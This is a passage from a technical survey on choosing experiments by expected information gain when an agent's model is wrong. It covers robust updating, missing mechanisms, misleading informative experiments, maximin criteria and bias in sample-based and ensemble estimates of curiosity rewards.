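| Signals, outliers | 0.124 | 0.051 | 0.065 | 0.039 |
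| Line, wrong noise | 0.162 | 0.131 | 0.140 | 0.113 |
| Drug, wrong noise | 0.237 | 0.240 | 0.280 | 0.204 |
| Shopper, wrong noise | 0.346 | 0.354 | 0.354 | 0.322 |
| Signals, wrong noise | 0.046 | 0.051 | 0.073 | 0.049 |

The evidence for the robust method is strongest with outliers. In the drug and signal problems, most of the improvement came from the Gibbs update, and the Gibbs EIG added a smaller gain. In the shopper problem with outliers, random choice did almost as well as the Gibbs EIG, with a difference well within the reported error. Ordinary EIG with Bayes' rule did slightly better in the signal problem with wrong noise, where the true noise was only 1.6 times the assumed noise and the agent had enough experiments (30) to average out the excess.

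The results for the line overstate the value of robustness. Methods that learn quickly had an advantage because the true coefficients lay far from the prior. With a noise standard deviation of 1, the new loss weights an ordinary reading about twice as heavily as Bayes' rule does. The Gibbs method had a lower error on this problem even when the noise model was correct, at 0.077 against 0.134.

In the drug problem, the Gibbs method's robustness made it less accurate when the noise model was correct. With only five experiments, its error was 0.348, compared with 0.111 for ordinary Bayes, because a learning rate of 0.2 discarded much of the information in the good readings. The right learning rate depends on how wrong the model is, but a designer has to set it before seeing any data. If it is too close to zero, the Gibbs EIG approaches zero for every experiment and the agent has no basis for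 choosing between them.

Learning the variance avoids that guess, so it is the better first choice when readings are merely noisier than expected. The designer can still use the ordinary EIG, and a few readings are enough to correct a large error in the assumed variance. When instruments or places differ in noise, each needs its own variance, and some readings must be used to find out which are noisy. Neither a single learned variance nor separate ones will correct the bias from one-sided glitches, since a larger symmetric variance leaves the centre in the wrong place. Correcting that bias requires a robust loss or a likelihood that explicitly includes the glitches.

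## When every hypothesis is wrong: missing mechanisms and robust design criteria

A learned variance or a robust loss helps an agent whose model is wrong only about how much outcomes scatter. A model can also lack a mechanism. For example, a scale may have an offset the agent never considered, or a response may level off where every hypothesis predicts it will keep rising. MacKay warned in 1992 that his criteria for choosing data assume a correct hypothesis space. If that assumption fails, an agent can keep gaining information by its own measure and get no closer to the truth.

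### Information gain when no hypothesis is true

The probabilities of an agent's hypotheses always add up to one, so an outcome that fits none of the hypotheses cannot lower every probability. It can only shift probability towards the hypotheses that fit it least badly, and that shift counts as learning when the reward is Bayesian surprise.

Suppose the agent from the background section still believes that the box is type A, with 80% green flashes, or type B, with 20%, but each flash of the lamp is really a fair coin toss between green and red. Greens and reds shift the odds equally far in opposite directions, so the odds wander without settling. Whenever they return to near even, the agent again earns a substantial curiosity reward for the next flash.

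If one of the two types were correct, the agent's expected total reward would be at most 0.693 nats. With the fair lamp, the agent receives about 5 nats on average over 100 presses and about 17 over 1,000. The total grows without limit, roughly as the square root of the number of presses. The reward per press shrinks, but far more slowly than it would with a correct model.

The lamp keeps producing reward because the two hypotheses are equally far from the truth. If it flashed green on 60% of presses, type A would be the closer of the two wrong hypotheses, and the agent would become almost certain of it. The reward would then fade, because it fades whenever beliefs settle, whether or not they are correct, and the agent would go on expecting 80% green.

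### The experiment the agent never runs

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Outgrow a Theory*, give a small example in which a missing mechanism stays hidden for good. The agent can choose between two experiments, and its model of them is

$$y \mid \xi_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(\theta, \sigma^2), \qquad y \mid \xi_2 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

The model is right about the first experiment. In the second, the outcomes really have mean $\Delta$ instead of zero.

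For example, suppose the first experiment is weighing a stone and the second is reading the empty scale. The agent assumes the empty scale reads zero, but the scale has an offset of $\Delta$. The weighings look normal because the agent can attribute the offset to the stone's weight.

As in the earlier stone example, the EIG of another weighing shrinks but never reaches zero. The EIG of reading the empty scale is zero, because $\theta$ does not appear in the likelihood of that reading. An agent that always picks the experiment with the higher EIG therefore weighs the stone forever and grows steadily more certain of a weight that is wrong by $\Delta$.

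Making the agent read the empty scale would not help by itself. If $\Delta$ is $2\sigma$, the Shannon surprise of that reading is on average 2 nats higher than the model predicts, but the Bayesian surprise is zero whatever the reading is, because the reading has the same probability for every weight. Neither EIG nor Bayesian surprise rewards the agent for finding evidence that its model is wrong.

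Unlike the reward in the noisy-TV failure, the reward for weighing the stone fades as it should, so a designer watching for a persistent reward would notice nothing unusual. The agent keeps weighing because its model assigns no value to checking the scale. Subtracting a penalty for each experiment would eventually make the agent stop weighing, but would still give it no reason to check the scale.

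### When missing structure passes for noise or change

The two failures occur together when a flexible part of the model can absorb what the rest cannot explain. Suppose an agent weighs one stone on two scales and assumes both are accurate, but one reads two noise standard deviations higher than the other. If the agent alternates between them and also learns the noise variance, it settles on a weight halfway between the two averages and a variance twice the true one. Its reward then fades. The agent has treated the difference between the scales as noise, although one extra parameter would have captured it.

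A model that allows for drift gives the opposite result. An agent might weigh a stone on a single scale whose readings rise and fall with the temperature of the room, and explain all change as a random walk in the stone's weight. If the best-fitting drift variance is a tenth of the noise variance, every further reading has an EIG of about 0.16 nats, as in the previous section. The agent keeps receiving reward for a regular daily cycle that it could have learned if its model had included temperature.

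### Rejecting a class of models

Ma and colleagues let the agent change its model. They call a structure together with all its possible parameter settings a class. At each step, their system proposes a change to the structure, called an edit, and an experiment that would show whether the edit is necessary. To score the pair, it measures how far the edited model's predictions $q$ are from the best that the current class can do:

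$$J = \inf_\theta \sum_\xi w(\xi)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(y \mid \xi)\,\|\,p(y \mid \theta, \xi)\bigr).$$

Here $w(\xi)$ is the share of readings that go to experiment $\xi$. A single setting of $\theta$ has to account for all of them.

In the two-scale example, $J$ is $2w(1-w)$ nats per reading, where $w$ is the share of readings from the first scale. It is zero when all the readings come from one scale, because some weight fits them perfectly, and it peaks at 0.5 when the agent divides its readings evenly. If the class also has a free noise variance, the peak falls to 0.35, which makes the missing mechanism harder to detect.

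A high $J$ is only a forecast. The decision to abandon a class depends on the data, through the ratio

$$E_n = \frac{\prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i(y_i \mid \xi_i)}{\sup_\theta \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid \theta, \xi_i)}.$$

The system must fix each prediction $q_i$ before it sees the outcome, but it scores the current class using the $\theta$ that best fits the outcomes in hindsight. If the class is correct, the probability that $E_n$ ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, however often the system checks and however it picks its experiments. Ma and colleagues allow a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting any correct class in the whole search and assign half of it to the first class, so the first threshold is 40. For the scale with an offset of $2\sigma$, each empty reading adds an average of 2 nats to $\log E_n$ if $q$ has the right offset. Since $\log 40$ is 3.7, about two readings are enough to reach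 the threshold.

They tested the system on 400 simulated dynamical systems, each with a mechanism that the starting model lacked. The missing mechanism could be an interaction between variables, a response that saturates, an outside force, higher-order dynamics, a dependence on past states or a distortion in the measurements. Each method could run up to 32 experiments. The table shows how often each method recovered the exact mechanism, and the average number of experiments and candidate models it used.

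| Method | Exact recovery | Experiments | Models fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments spread evenly | 47.0% | 30.9 | 38 |
| Experiments where candidate models disagree | 57.8% | 28.7 | 41 |
| Revision when fitting errors are large | 62.0% | 25.1 | 45 |
| Language-model system LLM-ACES | 73.5% | 24.9 | 168 |
| Language-model system LLM-AutoSciLab | 76.3% | 23.8 | 76 |
| Large fixed library of models | 77.0% | 26.8 | 422 |
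| Class test, with edits and experiments chosen separately | 79.5% | 21.6 | 68 |
| Class test, with edits and experiments chosen together | 89.5% | 18.7 | 46 |

Choosing experiments by disagreement is the closest of these methods to maximising EIG. It scored 11 points higher than even coverage, so the blind spot is not usually as complete as in the two-experiment example, but it scored 32 points lower than the full system. When Ma and colleagues refitted the class's $\theta$ separately for each experiment in the score, recovery dropped from 89.5% to 70.5%, which supports the argument about the two scales.

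Part of the lead comes from training on 2,000 environments from the same six families of mechanism, where the system learned to pair edits with experiments. Without that training, it recovered only 78.8%. The skill carried over to some unfamiliar problems. On 63 equation systems from a public collection, the full system recovered 69.8%, compared with 57.1% when it chose edits and experiments separately. On 60 systems from another collection, it recovered 73.3%, compared with 60.0% when it chose them separately.

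Another 200 environments contained mechanisms that no available edit could express, such as sudden switching or hysteresis, where a system's response depends on its history. The full system reported that its library was insufficient in 88% of these cases and accepted a wrong model in 5.5%. When the choices were made separately, the rates were 70% and 14%. The system can often detect that its library lacks a mechanism, but a person still has to add it.

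The guarantee against false rejection holds only if the class has the right noise model as well as the right mechanism. In simulations where the first class was adequate, the test rejected it 2.1% of the time, within the 2.5% limit. If real readings had heavier tails than the class allows, the test could reject a class whose mechanism was right, and the system might then add structure to explain glitches.

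### Data that make a wrong model worse

Sometimes the designer has no better model and only wants good predictions from the one available. The choice of experiments then determines which wrong answer the agent settles on. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, study this with a curve,

$$y = 1 + 2x - 0.5x^2 + \text{noise},$$

and an agent that fits a straight line to it.

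A fitted line is always least certain at one end of the range, so an agent that maximises EIG takes every reading at one end or the other. These are the best places to measure if the relationship is a straight line, but if it is a curve, the agent ends up with the line joining the two ends, which is too low everywhere in between. When test inputs are spread evenly over the range, that line has six times the mean squared error of the best possible line, even with unlimited data. This ratio is the same for any range and any amount of quadratic curvature. The agent would have found the best line if it had taken readings at random inputs.

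Tang and colleagues divide the error of any fitted model into three parts. Let $f^*$ be the true curve, $\bar f$ the best approximation in the model class and $\hat f$ the one the agent learned. Averaged over the test inputs, the squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\bar f - f^*)^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat f - \bar f)^2\bigr] + 2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\bar f - f^*)(\hat f - \bar f)\bigr].$$

No data can reduce the first part. The second measures how far the agent's curve is from the best approximation. The third, error amplification, depends on whether the two errors have the same sign. If the best approximation is 1 too high at some input and the agent's curve is another 1 above it, the squared error there is 4. If the agent's curve is 1 below the best approximation, the errors cancel. For straight-line fits, the third part averages to zero over the test inputs, so the sixfold error comes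 entirely from the first two.

Two proposed scores are meant to reduce these errors. The first multiplies the EIG by a factor that favours experiments resembling the test inputs. The second adds a further factor that favours inputs where the agent's curve differs from a second curve, trained to fit the same data but disagree with the first. In the polynomial experiment, the first score led to lower prediction error than either EIG or random choice, and the second lowered the error further. The second score also had the lowest error in two other tasks, locating signal sources and choosing times for blood samples. In both of these tasks, its data resembled the test inputs least, so resemblance alone cannot explain its lower error.

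The theory behind the second score is less convincing than the results. In the decomposition, errors that point the same way raise the total error. But the paper's upper bound on the error falls as the corresponding term on the training data rises, and the paper calls that case de-amplifying. These claims are compatible, since an upper bound can fall while the error rises, but such a bound is little help in choosing which data to collect. The score also uses only the size of the gap between two fitted curves, so it cannot show the direction of an error that both share.

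Both scores require the designer to know which inputs will matter. They also multiply the EIG, so an experiment with an EIG of zero, such as reading the empty scale, still scores zero.

### When a more informative experiment does harm

With a correct model and exact updating, better data never hurt on average. The statistician David Blackwell formalized this idea in the early 1950s. In his sense, one experiment is more informative than another if adding noise to its results can reproduce the other's results, without knowing the truth. For example, a precise scale is more informative than a noisy one because anyone can add noise to its readings. A measure of an experiment's value satisfies Blackwell monotonicity if it never ranks the version with added noise higher.

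*On the Misinformation in a Statistical Experiment* (Callahan and Catanach, 2026) shows that this axiom fails when the model is wrong or the agent updates its beliefs only approximately. The designs ranked most informative can then amplify a bias and leave the agent confident in a false conclusion.

The harm is easy to calculate for the stone. The agent's prior for the stone's weight, measured from a reference weight, has mean 0 and variance 1, and the true weight is drawn from that prior. All three scales in the table have an offset of 2 that the agent doesn't know about. The agent takes one reading and updates by Bayes' rule with the correct noise variance. Without a reading, its mean squared error is 1.

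| Noise variance | EIG | Average Bayesian surprise | Mean squared error after the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.20 nats | 2.85 nats | 3.40 |
| 1 | 0.35 nats | 0.85 nats | 1.50 |
| 10 | 0.05 nats | 0.06 nats | 0.94 |

The most informative scale does the most damage because the agent gives its readings the most weight. Only the noisiest scale leaves the agent better off than before. An agent that learns from realised surprise prefers the precise scale even more strongly, because the offset also shifts its beliefs, which increases the reward.

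Expected generalized information gain, or EGIG, is a score that takes this damage into account. Catanach and Das (2023), in *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, define it as

$$\mathrm{EGIG}(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}\left[\log \frac{p(\theta \mid y, \xi)}{p(\theta)}\right].$$

The score uses the agent's own prior and posterior but averages over the unknowns and outcomes that the true process generates. It is positive if the experiment raises the agent's log probability for the true value on average, and negative if it lowers it. For a scale with offset $c$ and noise variance $s^2$, the score equals the EIG minus $c^2/\bigl(2s^2(1+s^2)\bigr)$. From the most precise scale to the least, the three scores are −17.0, −0.65 and +0.03 nats, which reverses the EIG ranking.

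EGIG therefore violates Blackwell monotonicity, which is the correct behaviour in this example. Callahan and Catanach replace the usual axioms with more general ones and prove that EGIG satisfies them as a criterion that penalises inference errors. They also derive a second measure that penalises error in the model itself.

*Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) identifies exactly when more information can hurt if someone else will act on an experiment's results by a fixed rule. It treats Callahan and Catanach's misspecified inference as a special case. For rules that depend only on the correct posterior, more information never hurts if and only if the expected loss is a concave function of that posterior. A more informative experiment spreads beliefs out, and concavity means that this cannot raise the average loss.

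For example, suppose a regulator approves any drug that is at least 50% likely to work, although approving a useless drug causes a loss of 9 and refusing a good one causes a loss of 1. At a probability of 40%, the regulator refuses the drug and the expected loss is 0.4. A trial then moves the probability to 20% or 60%, with equal chances. At 20% the regulator still refuses, with an expected loss of 0.2, but at 60% it approves, with an expected loss of 3.6. The trial is informative, but under this rule it raises the average expected loss from 0.4 to 1.9.

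### Comparing the remedies

The remedies differ most clearly on the original problem, in which the agent can weigh the stone or read the empty scale. In the table, the weight has a prior variance of 1, the noise variance is 1 and the true offset is 2. Scores are in nats.

| Criterion | Weighing the stone | Reading the empty scale |
|---|---|---|
| EIG | 0.35 | 0 |
| EGIG, given the true offset | −0.65 | 0 |
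| Separation of the true offset from the agent's class | 0 | 2.00 |
| EIG about the weight with an offset in the model, after one weighing | 0.009 | 0.130 |
| Maximin score, with $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.05 | 0 |

EGIG protects the agent from experiments that would mislead it. Here it would stop the agent from weighing the stone, because that experiment has a negative score, which is worse than doing nothing. It would not send the agent to the empty scale, where the posterior stays the same and the score is zero. Its main drawback is that the designer has to describe the true process, which is normally unknown. Catanach and Das suggest using a set of plausible alternatives, or calculating how quickly the score changes as the true process departs from the model.

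Catanach and Das also propose a criterion for finding the error, called expected discriminatory information, which measures how well an experiment's data could distinguish the model from an alternative. The separation in the table, which follows Ma and colleagues' definition, has the same purpose, and it assigns all the value to the empty scale. An agent that follows it therefore takes readings that, under its current model, carry no information about the weight. The criterion also requires an alternative to test, so if nobody has thought of an offset, it gives no particular reason to look at an empty scale.

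#### Discrepancy terms

A designer can instead add the possible error to the model as another unknown, called a discrepancy term. An agent that allows for an offset with a prior variance of 4 weighs the stone once and then reads the empty scale, because that reading helps it interpret the weighing. It does this even when its score covers only the weight. Without the empty-scale reading, the variance of the weight could never fall below 0.8, however often the agent weighed the stone. An agent with a discrepancy term therefore takes longer to reach a conclusion, but it does not become certain of the wrong weight.

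The benefit depends on how the discrepancy connects the experiments. If the model gave each experiment its own independent offset, reading the empty scale would give no information about the weighing, and its score would return to zero. The designer could also reward the agent for learning the offsets, but that is risky when the discrepancy is very flexible. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* cites work by Feng and by Forster, Ivanova and Rainforth that adds components such as Gaussian processes to the model. If such a component could take a new value at every reading, an agent rewarded for learning it could collect reward endlessly, as with the random bits.

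#### The maximin design

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* needs no specific alternative. It treats the choice of experiment as a game against an opponent, called nature, who alters the joint distribution of unknowns and outcomes to make the experiment as uninformative as possible. A limit on the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the agent's model keeps nature from destroying all the information. The agent picks the experiment with the best worst case. The resulting score is Sibson's mutual information:

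$$I_\alpha(\xi) = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1} \log \int \left[\int p(\theta)\, p(y \mid \theta, \xi)^\alpha\, d\theta\right]^{1/\alpha} dy.$$

$\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as nature's limit loosens. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the score approaches the EIG. When $\alpha$ is just below 1, the score is roughly the EIG minus a penalty for experiments whose information gain varies a lot between outcomes. By the same argument, the agent should update with the likelihood raised to the power $\alpha$, the weakened update from the previous section.

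For one Gaussian reading with known noise, the score is $\tfrac12\log(1+\alpha v/s^2)$. It ranks instruments exactly as the EIG does, since both depend only on $v/s^2$. In the paper's straight-line test, the same experiment therefore scores highest for every $\alpha$, and any gain in accuracy from a lower $\alpha$ comes from the weaker update.

The choice of experiment did change in a second test, in which the agent divided 100 people between two versions of something and counted successes. The agent assumed fixed success rates, but the true rates varied between runs. Ordinary EIG put 41 people in the first group and gave an error of 0.106. With an $\alpha$ of 0.147, the maximin score put everyone in the second group, and the error fell to 0.071. At the same $\alpha$, the Gibbs EIG of Barlas and colleagues put 39 people in the first group and gave an error of 0.076. Since that split is close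 to the one ordinary EIG chose, most of the improvement again seems to come from the update.

The maximin score cannot correct the ranking of the three biased scales and still puts the most harmful one first. *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021) proves that this kind of mutual information obeys Blackwell monotonicity, so a blurred copy of an experiment never scores higher than the original. With an $\alpha$ of 0.1, the weaker update reduces the mean squared error after one reading from the most harmful scale from 3.40 to 1.28, which is still worse than taking no reading.

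The score is also zero for the empty scale at every $\alpha$, because nature's changes only reduce what the agent can learn about $\theta$ and never make checking the model worthwhile. The designer must choose $\alpha$ in advance, and the paper leaves open how to adjust it as data arrive. A low value can make the agent too cautious. *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* describes a narrower safeguard that uses the worst case over priors close to the agent's own and also makes estimates from random samples more stable.

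When the designer cannot list the ways a model might fail, the agent has to run some experiments that are worthless according to the model. Ma and colleagues' system gives a weight of 10% to covering the whole range of experiments. If the agent with the stone used every tenth experiment to try whatever it had tried least, it would read the empty scale twice in its first 20 experiments, and a class test would usually have enough evidence to reject the model soon afterwards. Under the same rule, an agent would occasionally look at a noisy television but would not keep watching it.

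## Computing the score with samples and neural networks

The examples so far had exact answers because they used a few hypotheses or Gaussian beliefs. In most models nobody can calculate the posterior or the EIG exactly, so the agent has to estimate its score from random samples or train neural networks to approximate its beliefs. The correct score for pure noise is zero, so even a small, persistent estimation error can keep an agent watching noise after everything else has become familiar.

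### Nested Monte Carlo

Monte Carlo methods replace an average over every possibility with an average over random samples. The EIG needs one such average inside another. Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2018), in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators*, analyse the standard procedure, which works as follows for an experiment $\xi$:

1. Draw a setting of the unknowns, $\theta_0$, from the prior.
2. Simulate an outcome $y$ using that setting.
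3. Compute $\log p(y \mid \theta_0, \xi)$.
4. Draw $M$ new settings from the prior, average the probabilities they give to $y$, and take the logarithm of that average.
5. Subtract the result of step 4 from the result of step 3.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 $N$ times and average the differences.

In symbols, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\log p(y_n \mid \theta_{n,0}, \xi) - \log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y_n \mid \theta_{n,m}, \xi)\right)\right].$$

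This estimate is too high on average. The inner average's errors cancel out over many repetitions, but an underestimate lowers the logarithm by more than an equal overestimate raises it. The logarithm in step 4 is therefore too low on average, and subtracting it makes the result too high. For the first press of the lamp's button, where the true EIG is 0.193 nats, the average estimates are as follows.

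| Inner samples $M$ | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.416 nats |
| 10 | 0.212 nats |
| 100 | 0.195 nats |

Raising $N$ makes the estimate less variable but does not reduce this bias. In a test problem with a known answer, Rainforth and colleagues kept $M$ fixed while $N$ grew, and the estimate settled on a wrong value. They prove that the mean squared error shrinks as $1/N + 1/M^2$, so in the long run it is best to increase $N$ in proportion to $M^2$. Reducing the typical error tenfold then takes about 1,000 times as many samples, compared with 100 times for an ordinary average.

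The bias does not attract the agent to pure noise. If the likelihood is an explicit formula that does not depend on the unknowns, every setting of them gives $y$ the same probability. Steps 3 and 4 then produce the same number, and the estimate is exactly zero for any $N$ and $M$. For the stone, the bias is roughly $v/(2Ms^2)$ when $M$ is large, so it favours the more precise scale. With 100 inner samples, the first reading scores 0.005 nats too high on a scale with noise variance 1 and 0.00005 nats too high on a scale with noise variance 100.

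When only a few outcomes are possible, the agent can avoid the inner sampling. Rainforth and colleagues draw $N$ settings and apply the entropy decomposition as if these were the only hypotheses, all equally likely. This uses $N$ samples instead of $NM$, and its mean squared error shrinks as $1/N$. The estimate is still exactly zero for pure noise, but it is slightly too low for other experiments and can never exceed $\log N$.

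Some faster estimators no longer give pure noise a score of exactly zero. Variational nested Monte Carlo draws its inner samples from a trained approximation to the posterior and reweights them to correct for the difference from the prior. Pure noise teaches the agent nothing, so the posterior is the same as the prior, but the approximation may not be. Suppose the prior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the approximation has a mean of 0.5. With 30 inner samples, pure noise then scores about 0.005 nats on average, as much as the hundredth reading of the stone, and the score stays there until someone improves the approximation or adds samples.

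### Counting outcomes

Nested Monte Carlo requires a formula for the likelihood, but some models are only simulators, which produce outcomes without giving their probabilities. A simple alternative is to simulate many outcomes under each hypothesis, count how often each outcome occurs, and compute the mutual information from the counts.

Here pure noise does score. Even if an outcome is equally probable under every hypothesis, random variation makes it appear more often under one than another, and the calculation treats the difference as information. With $H$ hypotheses, $C$ outcomes and $n$ simulated samples, the average score for a source that reveals nothing is about

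$$\frac{(H-1)(C-1)}{2n}.$$

This follows from a standard test for independence. When the two variables are independent, $2n$ times the estimated mutual information roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with mean $(H-1)(C-1)$.

With 2 hypotheses and 500 samples, a noise source with 2 outcomes appears to give 0.001 nats and one with 100 outcomes appears to give 0.099. The error grows with the variety of the noise, so an agent that scores experiments by counting would prefer more varied noise, as in the noisy television problem. After two green flashes, the lamp's true EIG is 0.045 nats, so this agent would leave the lamp to watch the 100-outcome source. Watching the source would not correct the error, because the error depends on the number of simulated samples and not on experience.

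The formula can give too high a score when samples are scarce. If an outcome is an image, every simulated sample may be unique, so each one appears to identify with certainty the hypothesis that produced it. With two equally likely hypotheses, an experiment that produces only noise would then score about 0.693 nats, the highest score possible.

A designer can subtract the expected bias, or estimate it by shuffling the hypothesis labels and repeating the calculation. Shuffling removes any real relationship, so whatever score remains is the bias. Beliefs sampled from a language model can have the same bias if the agent reduces them to counts.

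### Robust EIG

Jinwoo Go and Tobin Isaac's *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* addresses small samples and wrong priors together, because an estimate from a small sample behaves much like an exact calculation with a slightly wrong prior. They illustrate the problem of a wrong prior with two blood tests for a disease. Test A almost never misses the disease but gives a false positive for half of healthy patients. Test B is wrong 18.4% of the time, whether or not the patient has the disease. The scores below are in nats.

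| Prior probability of disease | EIG of test A | EIG of test B |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.195 | 0.208 |
| 50% | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| 60% | 0.223 | 0.208 |

A doctor who thinks the probability is about 50%, but could be wrong by ten points, is safer with test B because its lowest score is higher.

Robust EIG extends this reasoning to every prior $q$ whose Kullback-Leibler divergence from the agent's prior is at most $\epsilon$. The agent samples $N$ settings of the unknowns and, for each, estimates the divergence $d_i$ between that setting's prediction and the average prediction. The ordinary EIG is the average of the $d_i$. The robust score is

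$$\max_{\lambda > 0}\left[-\lambda\epsilon - \lambda\log\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{-d_i/\lambda}\right],$$

which gives more weight to the smaller values. When $\epsilon$ is close to zero, the score is close to the ordinary average, and when $\epsilon$ is large it falls to the smallest $d_i$. It is an approximation that lies at most $\epsilon$ above the true worst case. The calculation adds little work because it reuses estimates that the agent already needs.

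The weighting also counteracts the upward bias of nested sampling, where a few badly underestimated probabilities can produce very large scores. In a problem about dividing people between two groups, variational nested Monte Carlo with 30 inner samples overestimated the EIG of some designs and needed 100 or more to settle. With $\epsilon$ at 0.1, the robust version removed most of the excess using 30 samples and left the accurate estimates largely unchanged. In a problem about people's preferences, the same $\epsilon$ pushed the estimate below the true EIG. Go and Isaac could see this because they had computed the true values with large samples, which a designer who needs the correction would not have.

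Robust EIG does little to prevent the counting error. It gives less weight to unusually large $d_i$, but with two equally likely hypotheses, the 100-outcome noise source inflates both $d_i$ by about the same amount. It also treats the likelihood as certain, so it cannot correct a wrong noise model.

### Bayesian surprise from a network with uncertain weights

An agent that learns from images or a robot's sensors may need a model with thousands of unknowns. *VIME* (variational information maximizing exploration; Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) uses a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a probability distribution over each weight instead of a single value. The network predicts the next state from the current state and action, so the distributions over its weights represent the agent's beliefs about how the world works.

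The exact posterior over the weights is intractable, so VIME approximates it with a variational distribution that gives each weight an independent Gaussian with its own mean and standard deviation. After each action, the agent adjusts these means and standard deviations in one small step to make the new observation more probable, with a penalty for moving far from the old Gaussians. The reward is based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the old Gaussians to the adjusted ones, which approximates Bayesian surprise. The agent uses this adjustment only to compute the reward. It trains the network itself at regular intervals, on transitions drawn at random from a store of recent experience.

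With one uncertain weight that represents the stone's weight, the approximate surprise from a change in its mean is proportional to

$$\frac{v\,(y-m)^2}{s^4},$$

where $m$ is the current estimate. The squared error $(y-m)^2$ never fades under noise, so the reward fades only if training shrinks $v$. With an exact posterior $v$ does shrink, but training a large network on a limited store of data does not guarantee it.

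VIME then divides each reward by a typical value from recent trajectories, based on the median, and this can keep the reward from fading even when $v$ shrinks correctly. After many readings of the stone, the Bayesian surprise of each reading is proportional to its squared error, with a factor that falls as $1/n$. The median falls at the same rate, so the divided reward averages about 2.2 while the agent keeps weighing, because the average squared error of a Gaussian is 2.2 times the median. Houthooft and colleagues argue that only relative differences between rewards matter and that these disappear once the network has learned everything. In the stone example they do not disappear, because all the surprises shrink in proportion. The agent would still prefer a place with more to learn, but when no such place remained, its curiosity reward would be as large as before and could compete with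 the reward for its task.

The paper's experiments do not test whether approximate Bayesian surprise resists noise, because none includes a noisy television. In three simulated control tasks with rare rewards, agents that explored by adding random noise to their actions almost never reached the goal. Agents with VIME reached it in most cases and did much better than agents rewarded for prediction error. These results support the claim that approximate Bayesian surprise can guide exploration. Hou and colleagues add that methods of this kind require a lot of computation and are hard to scale to images.

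### Disagreement between networks

An ensemble is a simpler substitute for a posterior. The designer trains several networks on the same task from different random starting weights and treats each as a plausible hypothesis. If every network predicts a full distribution over outcomes, the EIG estimate is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average of their entropies. With $K$ networks, this estimate cannot exceed $\log K$, so five networks give at most 1.61 nats.

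Many systems skip the noise prediction and reward the variance among the networks' predicted averages. If the ensemble represents the posterior well, this variance is the $v$ of the stone example. But the EIG depends on $v/s^2$, and this reward leaves out the division by $s^2$. *CIG* (2026) divides by an estimate of the noise variance, which it gets from the errors of the ensemble's average prediction. It then scores the steps of an imagined 15-step movement jointly, so that later steps earn less for information that earlier ones would already provide. In three tasks in a simulated grid of rooms, with five runs each, CIG and Plan2Explore, an earlier ensemble method, kept succeeding when the rooms contained a noisy television, while agents without ensembles almost never did.

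#### Networks that keep disagreeing about noise

Disagreement between networks depends on their training and may not match the uncertainty of an exact posterior. Suppose each network estimates the stone's weight by averaging $n$ separate readings from a scale with noise variance $s^2$. The variance of their estimates is then $s^2/n$, which falls to 0.01 after 100 readings if $s^2 = 1$, but only after 10,000 if $s^2 = 100$. An agent rewarded for raw disagreement would stay with the noisier scale 100 times as long, although the EIG calculated from the networks' estimates would be the same for both scales after the same number of readings.

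Disagreement can also persist indefinitely if each network sees a different stream of readings and moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards every new one. The variance of the estimates then levels off at $0.053\,s^2$ instead of falling to zero. This is a full noisy-TV failure, because the reward is permanent and grows with the noise. Dividing by the noise variance stops that growth, but the agent still earns about 0.026 nats per reading. Shrinking the updates over time would let the estimates converge, but the agent would then adapt more slowly to real change.

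Large networks can also differ in their predictions because they have memorised different random details of their training examples. If the noise is in the input, as with a screen of random pixels, every frame is new to all the networks, and they may extrapolate from it differently even when their predictions match on familiar inputs.

#### Networks that agree too soon

The opposite error is to miss real uncertainty. If five networks all computed the average of the same readings, they would agree after the first reading. With no disagreement, the agent would stop weighing the stone, even though the exact posterior would still have a variance of 0.5.

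Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, measured a case of this kind in an agent with five output heads that learned from shared targets. The heads predicted future reward, not the next state. The variance between them fell to about $10^{-7}$ in one test environment and $10^{-8}$ in the other, and contributed practically nothing to the curiosity reward, which came instead from counts of how often the agent had tried each action in each situation. Ensembles that predict the next state may not converge as completely, but shared training data also push them toward agreement.

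Their agent also penalizes noise, so its target is the information gain minus $\lambda$ times the noise entropy. Penalizing noise, rather than just ignoring it, can make the agent avoid informative experiments. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the first press of the lamp's button scores $0.193 - 0.250$, or about −0.06 nats, so the agent would choose to do nothing. The system they built approximates both terms, and reduces or removes the penalty where the next few states are still unfamiliar.

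Furutanpey and Dustdar compared several rewards in two 10-by-10 grids, with 15 runs each. In one grid, the agent could catch randomly moving butterflies. An agent rewarded for ensemble disagreement caught 1.72 per episode, compared with 2.29 for a random walk and 3.47 for their agent. The other grid was a maze with a single exit. At its best, the disagreement agent reached the exit in every episode, compared with 79% for their agent. The butterfly result is weak evidence of attraction to noise, because only a reference agent received a reward for catches, and an agent that had learned all it could about butterflies would have no reason to approach them.

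Designers can make an ensemble more varied by giving each network different data or adding a fixed random function to each one's output. With too little variety, the ensemble understates uncertainty, and with too much, the networks disagree about things they could have learned. Unlike Bayes' rule, the training procedure does not determine the right amount of variety.

### Subtracting the predicted noise

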